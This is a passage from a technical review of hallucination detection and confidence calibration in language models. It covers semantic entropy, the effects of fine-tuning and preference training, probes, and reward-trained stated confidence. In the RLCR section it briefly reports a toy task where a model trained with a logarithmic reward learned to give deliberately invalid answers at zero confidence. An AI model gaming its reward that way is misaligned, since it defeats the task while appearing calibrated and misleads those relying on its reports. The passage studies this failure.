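Shorter answers may also explain the drops on NQ-Open. The probe reads the hidden state at the second-to-last token of the answer. Llama's NQ-Open answers shrank from about 12 tokens to about five after tuning, so this token now sits in a different kind of text. A linear probe at that position could lose accuracy even if the model held as much information as before. Hu and colleagues conclude only that their data show no general improvement in how the hidden states linearly encode correctness, and that the gains come from the models' output behaviour.

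### The few-shot format control

Hu and colleagues gave the original Llama a prompt with examples of short answers, without changing its weights. If the gains came from answering briefly, the prompt should reproduce them. It contained ten examples for the memory sets and five for SQuAD, where the researchers also told the model to use the exact words of the passage.

| Question set | Version | Mean length (tokens) | Standard deviation of length | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Degree score |
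|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.701 | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| | Prompted | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.675 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| | Low-rank average | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.747 | 0.762 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| | Prompted | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| | Low-rank average | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.715 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
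| | Prompted | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.767 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| | Low-rank average | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0.774 | 0.732 | 0.728 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains in detection follow a reduction in the variety of output formats, which they measure by the standard deviation of answer length, and that average length plays no comparable role. On SQuAD, the prompt halved this standard deviation, and detection improved. Detection got slightly worse on the datasets with questions answered from memory, where the prompt did not make answer lengths more uniform. Hu and colleagues add that only changing the weights reduces the variety of formats on such questions.

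However, the NQ-Open prompt is a weak control because it lowered the mean answer length by just one token, whereas fine-tuning lowered it by more than six. The median fell from 13 to 8 tokens but the upper quartile stayed at 16, so the prompt shortened some answers and left many others long. Since the prompted model's answers never matched the tuned model's format, its low AUROC does not show whether that format would have been enough. The comparison of spread may also be unfair. The original model's longest answer on both memory sets was exactly 20 tokens, while the prompted model's reached 39 on NQ-Open, so a length limit may have cut off the original's answers and made their lengths look more uniform than they were.

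SQuAD was the only dataset on which the control worked as intended, with the prompt producing short, uniform answers. There, the prompt recovered 5.2 of the 5.9 points that low-rank tuning added to semantic entropy's detection performance. The prompted model also beat the low-rank average on the degree score and all four detectors based on token probabilities. These results support a readout gain that needs no change in the weights.

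The standard deviations are also a problematic measure of variety because they appear to describe answer lengths across different test questions, while semantic entropy depends on variation among the ten samples for one question. A model that always answers one question with "Paris" and another with the same 15-token book title has very different answer lengths across questions but no variation within either question. A model could also give answers of similar length throughout and still name a different city each time it is asked the same question.

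Even taken at face value, the drop in length spread does not predict the size of the gains well. The spread fell by about 64% on the two memory sets and by 34% on SQuAD, but SelfCheckGPT gained about two points on each memory set and 5.5 on SQuAD. The degree score gained nothing on TriviaQA. A more direct test would reduce each of the original model's ten samples to its bare answer, for example with an extraction model, and then recompute semantic entropy.

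The first version of the paper called fine-tuning an "epistemic regularizer", which suggests that it improves how well the model's uncertainty reflects its knowledge. The revision does not claim a gain in calibration or "uncertainty awareness", on the grounds that the data do not establish one. The revision's position is better supported, because Hu and colleagues do not report calibration error. They still describe the original models as overconfident, because 34.7% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open had below-median uncertainty by sequence probability. Tuning lowered that share by up to five points. But the threshold is each model's own median, so about half of its answers count as confident however high or low its probabilities are. The share therefore depends on how the answers rank, and it cannot show whether the model's probabilities are too high for its accuracy.

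Dataset patterns could also explain the results, because every tuned model was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, and the format control cannot detect such patterns.

### Training a model to vary its answers

The opposite intervention, training models to give more varied answers, can also improve detection. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tried this in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* after noticing that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, however well the answers are grouped.

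To create the training data, a language model rewrites each question's reference answer nine times. To avoid repetition, the model receives its earlier versions as input and samples at a rising temperature. A judge model then checks the set of paraphrases and discards all of them if they differ on the facts. In the supervised version of the method, each paraphrase becomes a separate training target for the same question.

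Another version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The preferred response is a series of varied paraphrases, and the rejected one is a series of near-copies. In both versions, all the answers are meant to be correct, and the data doesn't include labels showing which questions the model gets wrong.

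To test detection, Li and colleagues graded one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.05 and computed semantic entropy from nine samples at 0.8. The table shows AUROC for the original model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the supervised and DPO methods combined. The last column shows a cross-scoring test, which uses the tuned model's semantic entropy to predict errors in the original model's answers.

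| Model | Question set | Original | Ordinary tuning | Varied tuning | Tuned entropy, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.772 | 0.637 |
| | SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.616 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 0.703 |
| | SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.665 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.668 |
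| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.839 | 0.744 |
| | SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.768 |

Varied tuning beat the original model in all nine cases, by 4.9 points on average. Ordinary tuning accounts for about half of that, with an average gain of 2.4 points, which broadly agrees with the results of Hu and colleagues. Varied tuning beat ordinary tuning by 0.6 to 4.0 points.

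Any single difference of this size could be noise. Allowing for rounding, all 45 accuracy figures in the study are multiples of 0.25%, which is consistent with each test using 400 questions. If the model answers a third of 400 questions correctly, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 2.5 points. All nine differences are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any one of them.

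Part of the gain might also come from the grading. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or the reference entailed it. The reference "water" does not entail "distilled water electrolysis", so right answers from a model that has learned to embellish may be marked wrong. Samples for those answers would also tend to vary, which would raise AUROC without better detection of real errors. Accuracy on TriviaQA did fall by 4.8 to 8.3 points after the combined training. But DPO alone left accuracy there unchanged or slightly higher and still raised AUROC by 1.6 to 7.5 points, so lower measured accuracy cannot explain all of the gain.

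Changing how the original model samples recovers some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. For Mistral on SQuAD, this raised AUROC from 0.653 to 0.739, while the best tuned version reached 0.765. For Qwen on NQ-Open, it raised AUROC from 0.699 to 0.727, while the best tuned version reached 0.774. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning because it uses the best of several tuned versions in each setting. For Mistral, most of the information was therefore available from the original weights with a different sampling rule.

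The cross-scoring test avoids the problem of changed answers. The tuned model's entropy did better than the original model's own entropy in four of the nine cases and worse in five, with an average loss of 2.0 points. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.745 with the original model's entropy to 0.637 with the tuned model's. Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a more general uncertainty signal, since all nine values are above chance. But this is weak evidence, because any related model for which the same questions are hard would also score above chance.

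The losses do not prove that tuning made uncertainty estimates worse either, because the tuned model's estimates may have improved for its own new answers and worsened for answers it no longer gives. The tuned Qwen model's entropy did better on all three question sets, by 1.2 to 5.3 points, which is the best evidence in the study that tuning added something useful beyond changing the answers. The tuned Llama model's entropy did worse on all three, so the study does not show that tuning improves internal uncertainty in general.

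### Why less variety and more variety can both help

Hu and colleagues link better detection to more uniform outputs, and Li and colleagues link it to more varied ones. The two findings are compatible because semantic entropy mixes variety of meaning with variety of form. Suppose that the entailment test sometimes splits one meaning C into several groups G but never merges different meanings. Then the measured entropy has exactly two parts:

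H(G) = H(C) + Σ P(c) H(G | c)

H(C) is the spread over meanings, and the sum is the extra entropy from splitting answers that mean the same thing. In the earlier example about Canberra, H(C) was 0.80 nats and the sum was 0.48 nats. Detection improves if the sum shrinks, particularly for right answers, or if H(C) grows more for wrong answers than for right ones.

In a made-up example, a model answers three questions ten times each. It gets the first question right, but five of the answers add a detail, so the test puts those five in a separate group. It gets the second wrong, with eight answers sharing one meaning and two sharing another. On the third, it gives the same wrong answer ten times.

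| | Original | After training for uniform wording | After training for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, mixed detail | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Wrong answer, two meanings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answer, always repeated | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| AUROC | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Uniform wording gives the right answer lower entropy than the wrong answer with two meanings, but the repeated error now has the same entropy as the right answer, so it still goes undetected. Training for variety separates the repeated error from the right answer if the wrong answers scatter more than the right ones. If the right answer had split into six equal groups instead, its entropy would be 1.79 and detection would fail again.

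In an example from Li and colleagues, the tuned model's answers varied on a question the original model got wrong but were consistent on a question the tuned model got right, as hallucination detection requires. When asked what colour uniforms the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, the original model answered "Orange" nine times, although they wore white. After tuning, its samples included silver and blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. When asked what substance electrolysis can turn into oxygen and hydrogen, the tuned model varied its phrasing but named water every time.

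It is unclear whether the training revealed uncertainty the model already had or created it. The original model may have held "orange" less firmly than "water", in a way that its nine identical samples did not show. Training for variety may then have exposed the difference, which would be a readout gain. Alternatively, the training may have damaged weakly held associations and left well-known facts alone. Orange is one of the team's colours and was a plausible guess, but none of the nine tuned samples mentions it. The detector benefits in both cases, but in the second it benefits because the model has become less stable, not because the model has a better estimate of its own errors.

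Some questions also allow several correct answers. When asked for a reason South Carolina gave for leaving the Union, Llama answered "preservation of slavery" in some samples and "states' rights" in others, so its semantic entropy was high even though its graded answer was correct. Li and colleagues blame such cases for the weaker results of Mistral and Llama on NQ-Open. Training for variety would tend to make such cases more common.

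### What instruction and preference training do to calibration

Both studies began with models that had already gone through general post-training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, supervised training on requests and good responses. Preference training then raises the probability of responses that people or automated graders prefer, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or DPO. Most of the recent evidence indicates that post-training as a whole makes models' probabilities less calibrated, even when accuracy improves.

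The size of the effect varies a lot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six models. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the tuned models' usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE, so part of the overconfidence comes from the format, which a developer can change without retraining.

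*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found much larger increases in ECE on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Across seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 before post-training to 0.33–0.66 afterwards, while accuracy changed by no more than three points. For Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 39.8% and ECE was 0.53 after post-training. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 93%.

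These comparisons use finished chat models, so they cannot separate the effects of supervised training from those of preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates them for one Mistral 7B lineage. It measures calibration over meanings, so if 70% of a model's samples share a meaning, that meaning should be right about 70% of the time. The version trained with DPO, a preference-training method, was significantly miscalibrated, while the pre-trained and supervised versions were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training objective. Pre-training and supervised tuning use a proper loss, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, and DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also reports that well-calibrated pre-trained models tend to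 become poorly calibrated after preference training.

A proper loss does not guarantee calibration on new questions, though. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised instruction tuning can significantly degrade calibration even without preference training. Label smoothing, which assigns a little of the target probability to tokens other than the reference, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and training set, with little loss of accuracy. Wang, Shi and colleagues report in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training on facts a model has already learned makes it overconfident, while training on new facts improves calibration.

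The last finding may apply to the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Their original Llama already answered about two thirds of a sample of TriviaQA questions correctly, so much of its training set probably consisted of questions it could already answer. If Wang and colleagues are right, its calibration could have worsened while its AUROC rose, but this can't be checked without calibration figures. The increases in ECE don't prove a loss of information about errors either, since rescaling might undo most of them.

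A loss of variety threatens detectors that compare samples more directly than miscalibration does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models' samples follow a stated distribution, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 is a perfect match). For OLMo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 after pre-training to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further pre-training on code did not have this effect in another model, so additional training does not always reduce variety. Following a stated distribution is a different task from expressing doubt about a fact, but both require a model to spread its samples.

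*The Alignment Tax* (2026) followed a model from pre-training through supervised tuning to preference training with DPO, using 200 questions. DPO reduced average token entropy by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776. It also raised the share of questions on which all sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning from 0% to 4%. The paper calls this a collapse in diversity, though it affected only 4% of questions. On those questions, semantic entropy is zero whether the answers are right or wrong, so it cannot rank them, but token entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.603. Preference training can therefore remove the uncertainty signal from semantic entropy while leaving some of it in token entropy.

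Chat models are also more sensitive to how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The pre-trained model was already well calibrated on each paraphrase, and combining its answers over several paraphrases barely improved its calibration. The chat model's answers changed more from one paraphrase to the next, so ten samples for a single wording may understate how unsure a chat model is about the fact itself.

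The gains from task tuning may therefore partly reverse a loss from general post-training. If that training made the original Llama wordier and its samples less informative, tuning on 2,500 short reference answers could restore a signal that the pre-trained model already had. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the pre-trained versions of their models, so their results don't show whether a tuned model's errors are easier to detect than the pre-trained model's.

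## Experiments that train a detector on graded answers

Researchers have also trained predictors on a model's own answers, graded as right or wrong. The task training in the previous section did not include these grades. The predictor's confidence is its estimate of the probability that an answer is right, and the detector score is one minus this confidence.

Besides a probe or a low-rank adapter, the predictor can be an added output head that turns the last hidden state into a probability. Training can update the rest of the model along with the head. Alternatively, the answering model can write its confidence after its answer, such as "70%", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Training then changes which numbers the model writes.

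### What the training rewards

Probes, heads and adapters usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i [c_i ln q_i + (1 − c_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

Here c_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q_i is the predicted confidence. If the predictor cannot distinguish between a group of answers, it gives them all the same confidence q. When a share p of them is right, their average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. For p = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, but 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper loss, or proper scoring rule, as is the Brier score.

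However, p is a frequency in the training data, and it depends on which features the predictor uses. In the earlier example of a dataset with equal numbers of year and country questions, a model got 60% of the years and 20% of the countries wrong. A predictor that gives every year a confidence of 0.4 and every country 0.8 matches the frequencies of correct answers in this dataset. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.6. If the error rates are reversed on a new dataset, its Brier score rises to 0.36, while the constant still gets 0.24.

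If the hidden states also encode which individual years the model is unsure about, a predictor that uses this along with the question type gets a lower loss than one that uses the question type alone. Training therefore does not favour shortcuts like question type over real uncertainty, but the loss does not measure whether a feature will work on other data.

### Two early experiments

Kadavath and colleagues trained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each TriviaQA question, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which approximates a target of 0.67. The researchers added an output head, trained the whole model with cross-entropy, and read the prediction at the last token of the question, so the prediction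 cannot depend on any particular answer.

The table shows results for the largest model. The AUROC here measures how well the head separates questions that the model usually gets right (in more than half of the 30 attempts) from the rest. In LAMBADA, the model must supply a missing word in a story. The four training tasks are all those in the table except GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
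|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off, which gave it a high Brier score. On LAMBADA it gave low confidence to nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Training on all four tasks fixed both problems, but those tasks were then no longer new, so GSM8K is the only real test of transfer. There, more varied training raised AUROC by 13 points, but the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A low Brier score is easy to get on GSM8K, because the model fails most of these problems and low confidence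 is usually right.

Kapoor and colleagues gave their predictors the answer as well as the question. They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU was not among the 16, so their main results are already on a new dataset, though it resembles some of the training sets. They used MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

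A probe on frozen features beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, good results required using an adapter and asking the model whether the answer was correct. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. A penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's mainly improved calibration. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.108, averaged over six models, but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

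The adapter also worked about as well on social science questions, which were almost absent from its training data, as on other subjects. An adapter trained on multiple-choice questions did well on open-ended ones, but the frozen probe did not. The adapter gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained methods did.

The hardest test used 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no code. Compared with asking the model whether its answer was true, the adapter raised AUROC from 0.569 to 0.800 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.662 to 0.851 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.471 to 0.702 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214 for Mistral 7B but rose slightly for the other two. The Llama result is almost uninformative because the model solved only two problems, and the AUROC depends on where those two rank. Mistral 7B solved 17, and its AUROC has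 a standard error of about five or six points, so its 19-point gain is probably real but imprecise.

### Linear probes and adapters

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) extends the comparison to long answers, which can each contain many right and wrong names. It trains detectors to score individual tokens, so they can flag a wrong entity while the model is still writing. On long answers, linear probes had AUROCs above 0.85 and low-rank adapters above 0.89, while an entropy baseline scored between 0.65 and 0.74. These figures include a long-form set held out from training. For three other models, adapters trained on only 2,000 annotated answers per model reached 0.87 to 0.90.

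The adapters' advantage over entropy is smaller on short answers. On TriviaQA, the adapters scored an AUROC above 0.96, but entropy reached 0.94 for one of the two main models and 0.84 for the other. Even on long answers, the best detectors, with an AUROC near 0.9, missed about 30% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones.

An adapter may beat a linear probe because it computes something about correctness that no linear function of the original hidden states provides, or because it fits the patterns in its training data more closely. A higher score on similar data could come from either. In experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, the adapter also succeeded on new question formats, which is better evidence that it does more than fit one dataset.

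### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model's verbalized confidence is harder to train with labels, because nobody can observe the probability it should state. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model states its confidence in an answer, a grader checks the answer, and a proper scoring rule computes a reward from the confidence and the grade. Over many questions, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches how often such answers are right.

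In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. During training, the model first wrote an answer. The researchers then held that answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence, using the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence as a probability. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, so changed answers are unlikely to explain much of the result.

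They also tested the trained model on two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, and MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions.

| Method | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | CommonsenseQA AUROC | CommonsenseQA ECE | MedQA AUROC | MedQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 0.586 | 0.346 | 0.543 | 0.282 | 0.508 | 0.448 |
| Trained probe | 0.817 | 0.019 | 0.537 | 0.482 | 0.551 | 0.210 |
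| Reward-trained confidence | 0.859 | 0.023 | 0.639 | 0.293 | 0.665 | 0.115 |

On TriviaQA, training raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, but the lower figure comes from the model's stated confidence, which is a weak baseline. Without any training, the share of sampled answers that agree had an AUROC of 0.821, and sequence probability had 0.780. All but about four points of the gain could therefore come from information already available in the model's outputs. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state contained the information and that training taught the model to express it, which would be a readout gain.

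The grading may also have inflated the TriviaQA result. An answer counted as right if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeded 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the answer. "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.4 against the reference "Canberra", so this correct answer counts as wrong. A model can earn reward on such data by stating low confidence in wordy answers. This problem does not affect the multiple-choice sets, where the trained model beat the probe by about ten points or more.

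The comparison with the probe is less clear for other models. On TriviaQA, the probe and the reward-trained confidence had similar AUROCs for Gemma 2 9B, at 0.869 and 0.865. For Qwen2.5 3B, the trained confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.907 against 0.798, but the two scores cover different sets of errors, because 25% of the answers were correct in the probe's test and 42% in the trained confidence's test.

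Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model earns 1 for a right answer, minus a Brier penalty on its confidence:

R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

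The first term grows with p, and the second is zero when the stated confidence equals p. The model therefore scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The scoring rule matters here because the model can also change its answer. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for truthfully reporting a confidence of p is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward, exactly 0. Damani and colleagues showed this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next draw from five options. With the logarithmic version, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its ECE was 0 and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The logarithmic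 version did not collapse this way on a real question set, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the answers fixed.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two passages. They removed one of the relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model could not answer many questions from the text. The HotpotQA test questions kept both passages. They also tested the model on six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure factual questions), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (hard science questions) and two sets of mathematics problems.

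Every row of the table except the first and last scores the answers of a model trained with a reward for correctness alone. The classifier is a separate language model trained on that model's graded answers.

| Method | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
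| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA itself, RLCR was the best calibrated method, but token probabilities ranked answers better, with a higher AUROC. Token probabilities need no training on graded answers, and rescaling them might have corrected much of their calibration error. The evidence for better uncertainty estimates is stronger on the other six datasets, where RLCR beat every alternative by at least eight points of AUROC. Differences in error rate between datasets cannot have produced this gain, because the AUROC was averaged over the datasets instead of being calculated on pooled answers.

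The result also holds for other starting models. On the new sets, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.56 to 0.65 for OLMo 2 7B. Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than from the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model trained for correctness alone lowered its ECE on the new sets only from 0.46 to 0.39, while RLCR had an ECE of 0.26 even without the written analysis.

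The averages hide large differences between datasets. The answering models were right on about 12% of SimpleQA questions and about 61% of TriviaQA questions:

| Method | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy loss | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

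No method was well calibrated on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The Brier classifier looks well calibrated on SimpleQA, but probably only because it gave low confidence on both datasets. If all of its calibration error on TriviaQA is underconfidence, its average confidence there was about 25%. It may have learned that questions without a relevant passage usually get wrong answers, which was probably true in the HotpotQA training data and happens to be true of SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues describe a similar coincidence on CommonsenseQA. The model trained for correctness alone always stated a confidence of 85% to 100%, and it looked well calibrated because about 90% of its answers were right. A low ECE on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence that calibration has transferred.

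When the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR was clearly worse than the classifiers on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. On five other datasets, it did slightly better than the better classifier, with 0.60 against 0.57. A variant that began with supervised training on 500 written analyses of uncertainty reached 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on the other datasets. But its accuracy on those datasets was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8% and lowered AUROC to 0.62. Some of the variant's advantage may therefore have come from errors that were unusually easy to spot, although the new prompt also lowered AUROC on mathematics by 0.03.

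*RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same Brier reward with the confidence the model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

### How far confidence training carries over

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the training and test sets systematically. It reports two AUC measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, before and after fine-tuning, and the table shows one of them.

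| Training data | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| All three | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.59 | 0.68 |
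| All three | MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All three | LegalBench (law) | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Training on one dataset raised the score on that dataset by 6 to 15 points but changed scores on the other two by an average of only half a point. On the study's other measure, training on one dataset lowered scores on the others by an average of about two points. So most of what the model learned from one dataset helped only with similar questions.

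Training on all three sets helped more on new subjects, with gains of three to nine points in the table. On the other measure, results improved on two of the three test sets and got worse on LegalBench. The comparison between narrow and varied training is inexact because the test sets differ, but it agrees with the GSM8K result of Kadavath and colleagues. Varied data makes a shortcut from any single dataset less useful during training, so the model is more likely to learn something general.

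The kind of confidence task also mattered. When the model trained on the same three datasets but on a different task, its scores on the original task changed by −2 to +5 points. If training had improved the model's general estimate of its own errors, the gains should have been larger, unless the new task taught it little about how to state that estimate.

### Uncertainty or question difficulty

The strongest evidence for this kind of training comes from reward-trained models. A model trained with RLCR on questions about supplied passages gave confidence that also predicted errors on TriviaQA, where it had to answer from memory. In *Rewarding Doubt*, training on trivia improved the ranking of medical exam answers by confidence. Patterns in one dataset's wording or answer types are unlikely to explain these results, since few of them recur in the test data. Before training, the models' stated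 confidence was nearly useless on these test sets, so the training helps applications that rely on stated confidence, even if the models already contained the information.

The models may instead have learned to recognise difficult questions, a skill that can also carry over to new datasets. The head that Kadavath and colleagues trained takes only the question as input, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia.

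Kapoor and colleagues tested the sceptic's explanation. They kept the questions and grades in the training data but replaced each of the model's answers with an incorrect option. The answers then carried no information about the grades, so the adapter could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It did about as well as the probe on frozen features that had trained on the real answers, but much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Question difficulty thus accounts for a good part of what an adapter learns from the real answers, but not all of it.

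Damani and colleagues also found evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. They sampled 16 complete solutions to each question and compared the spread of the stated confidences with the spread over 16 analyses of a single fixed solution. The confidences varied noticeably more across solutions than across analyses of the same solution. If confidence depended only on the question, the two spreads should have been about the same.

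They also summed the model's average confidence in each distinct answer to a question. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. A score that measured only difficulty would give two competing answers to an easy question 0.8 each, for a sum of 1.6. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered tightly around 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained only for correctness. The model's confidence therefore distinguished between competing answers, but less reliably outside its training domain.

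These results show that the trained confidence depends on the answer, but not that it draws on the answering model's own uncertainty. Another model could also judge that an answer looks implausible, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral models often predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did.

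## Baselines that have no access to the model's uncertainty

Some of a model's errors are predictable without any information about its uncertainty. To find out how many, researchers can build a baseline predictor that uses only one kind of information, such as the type of task, the question, or the length of the answer, and score it on the same answers as the detector. If the baseline's AUROC is close to the detector's, the detector's AUROC is weak evidence that it measures the model's uncertainty.

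Even if a baseline performs as well as the detector, the two may rely on different information, because scores with equal AUROCs can rank the answers quite differently. If the detector performs better, that does not prove it uses the model's uncertainty, since it may rely on some other pattern that the baseline leaves out.

### Task type

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a simple rule on RAGTruth, a benchmark with three tasks: answering everyday questions from supplied text, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). The rule labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct.

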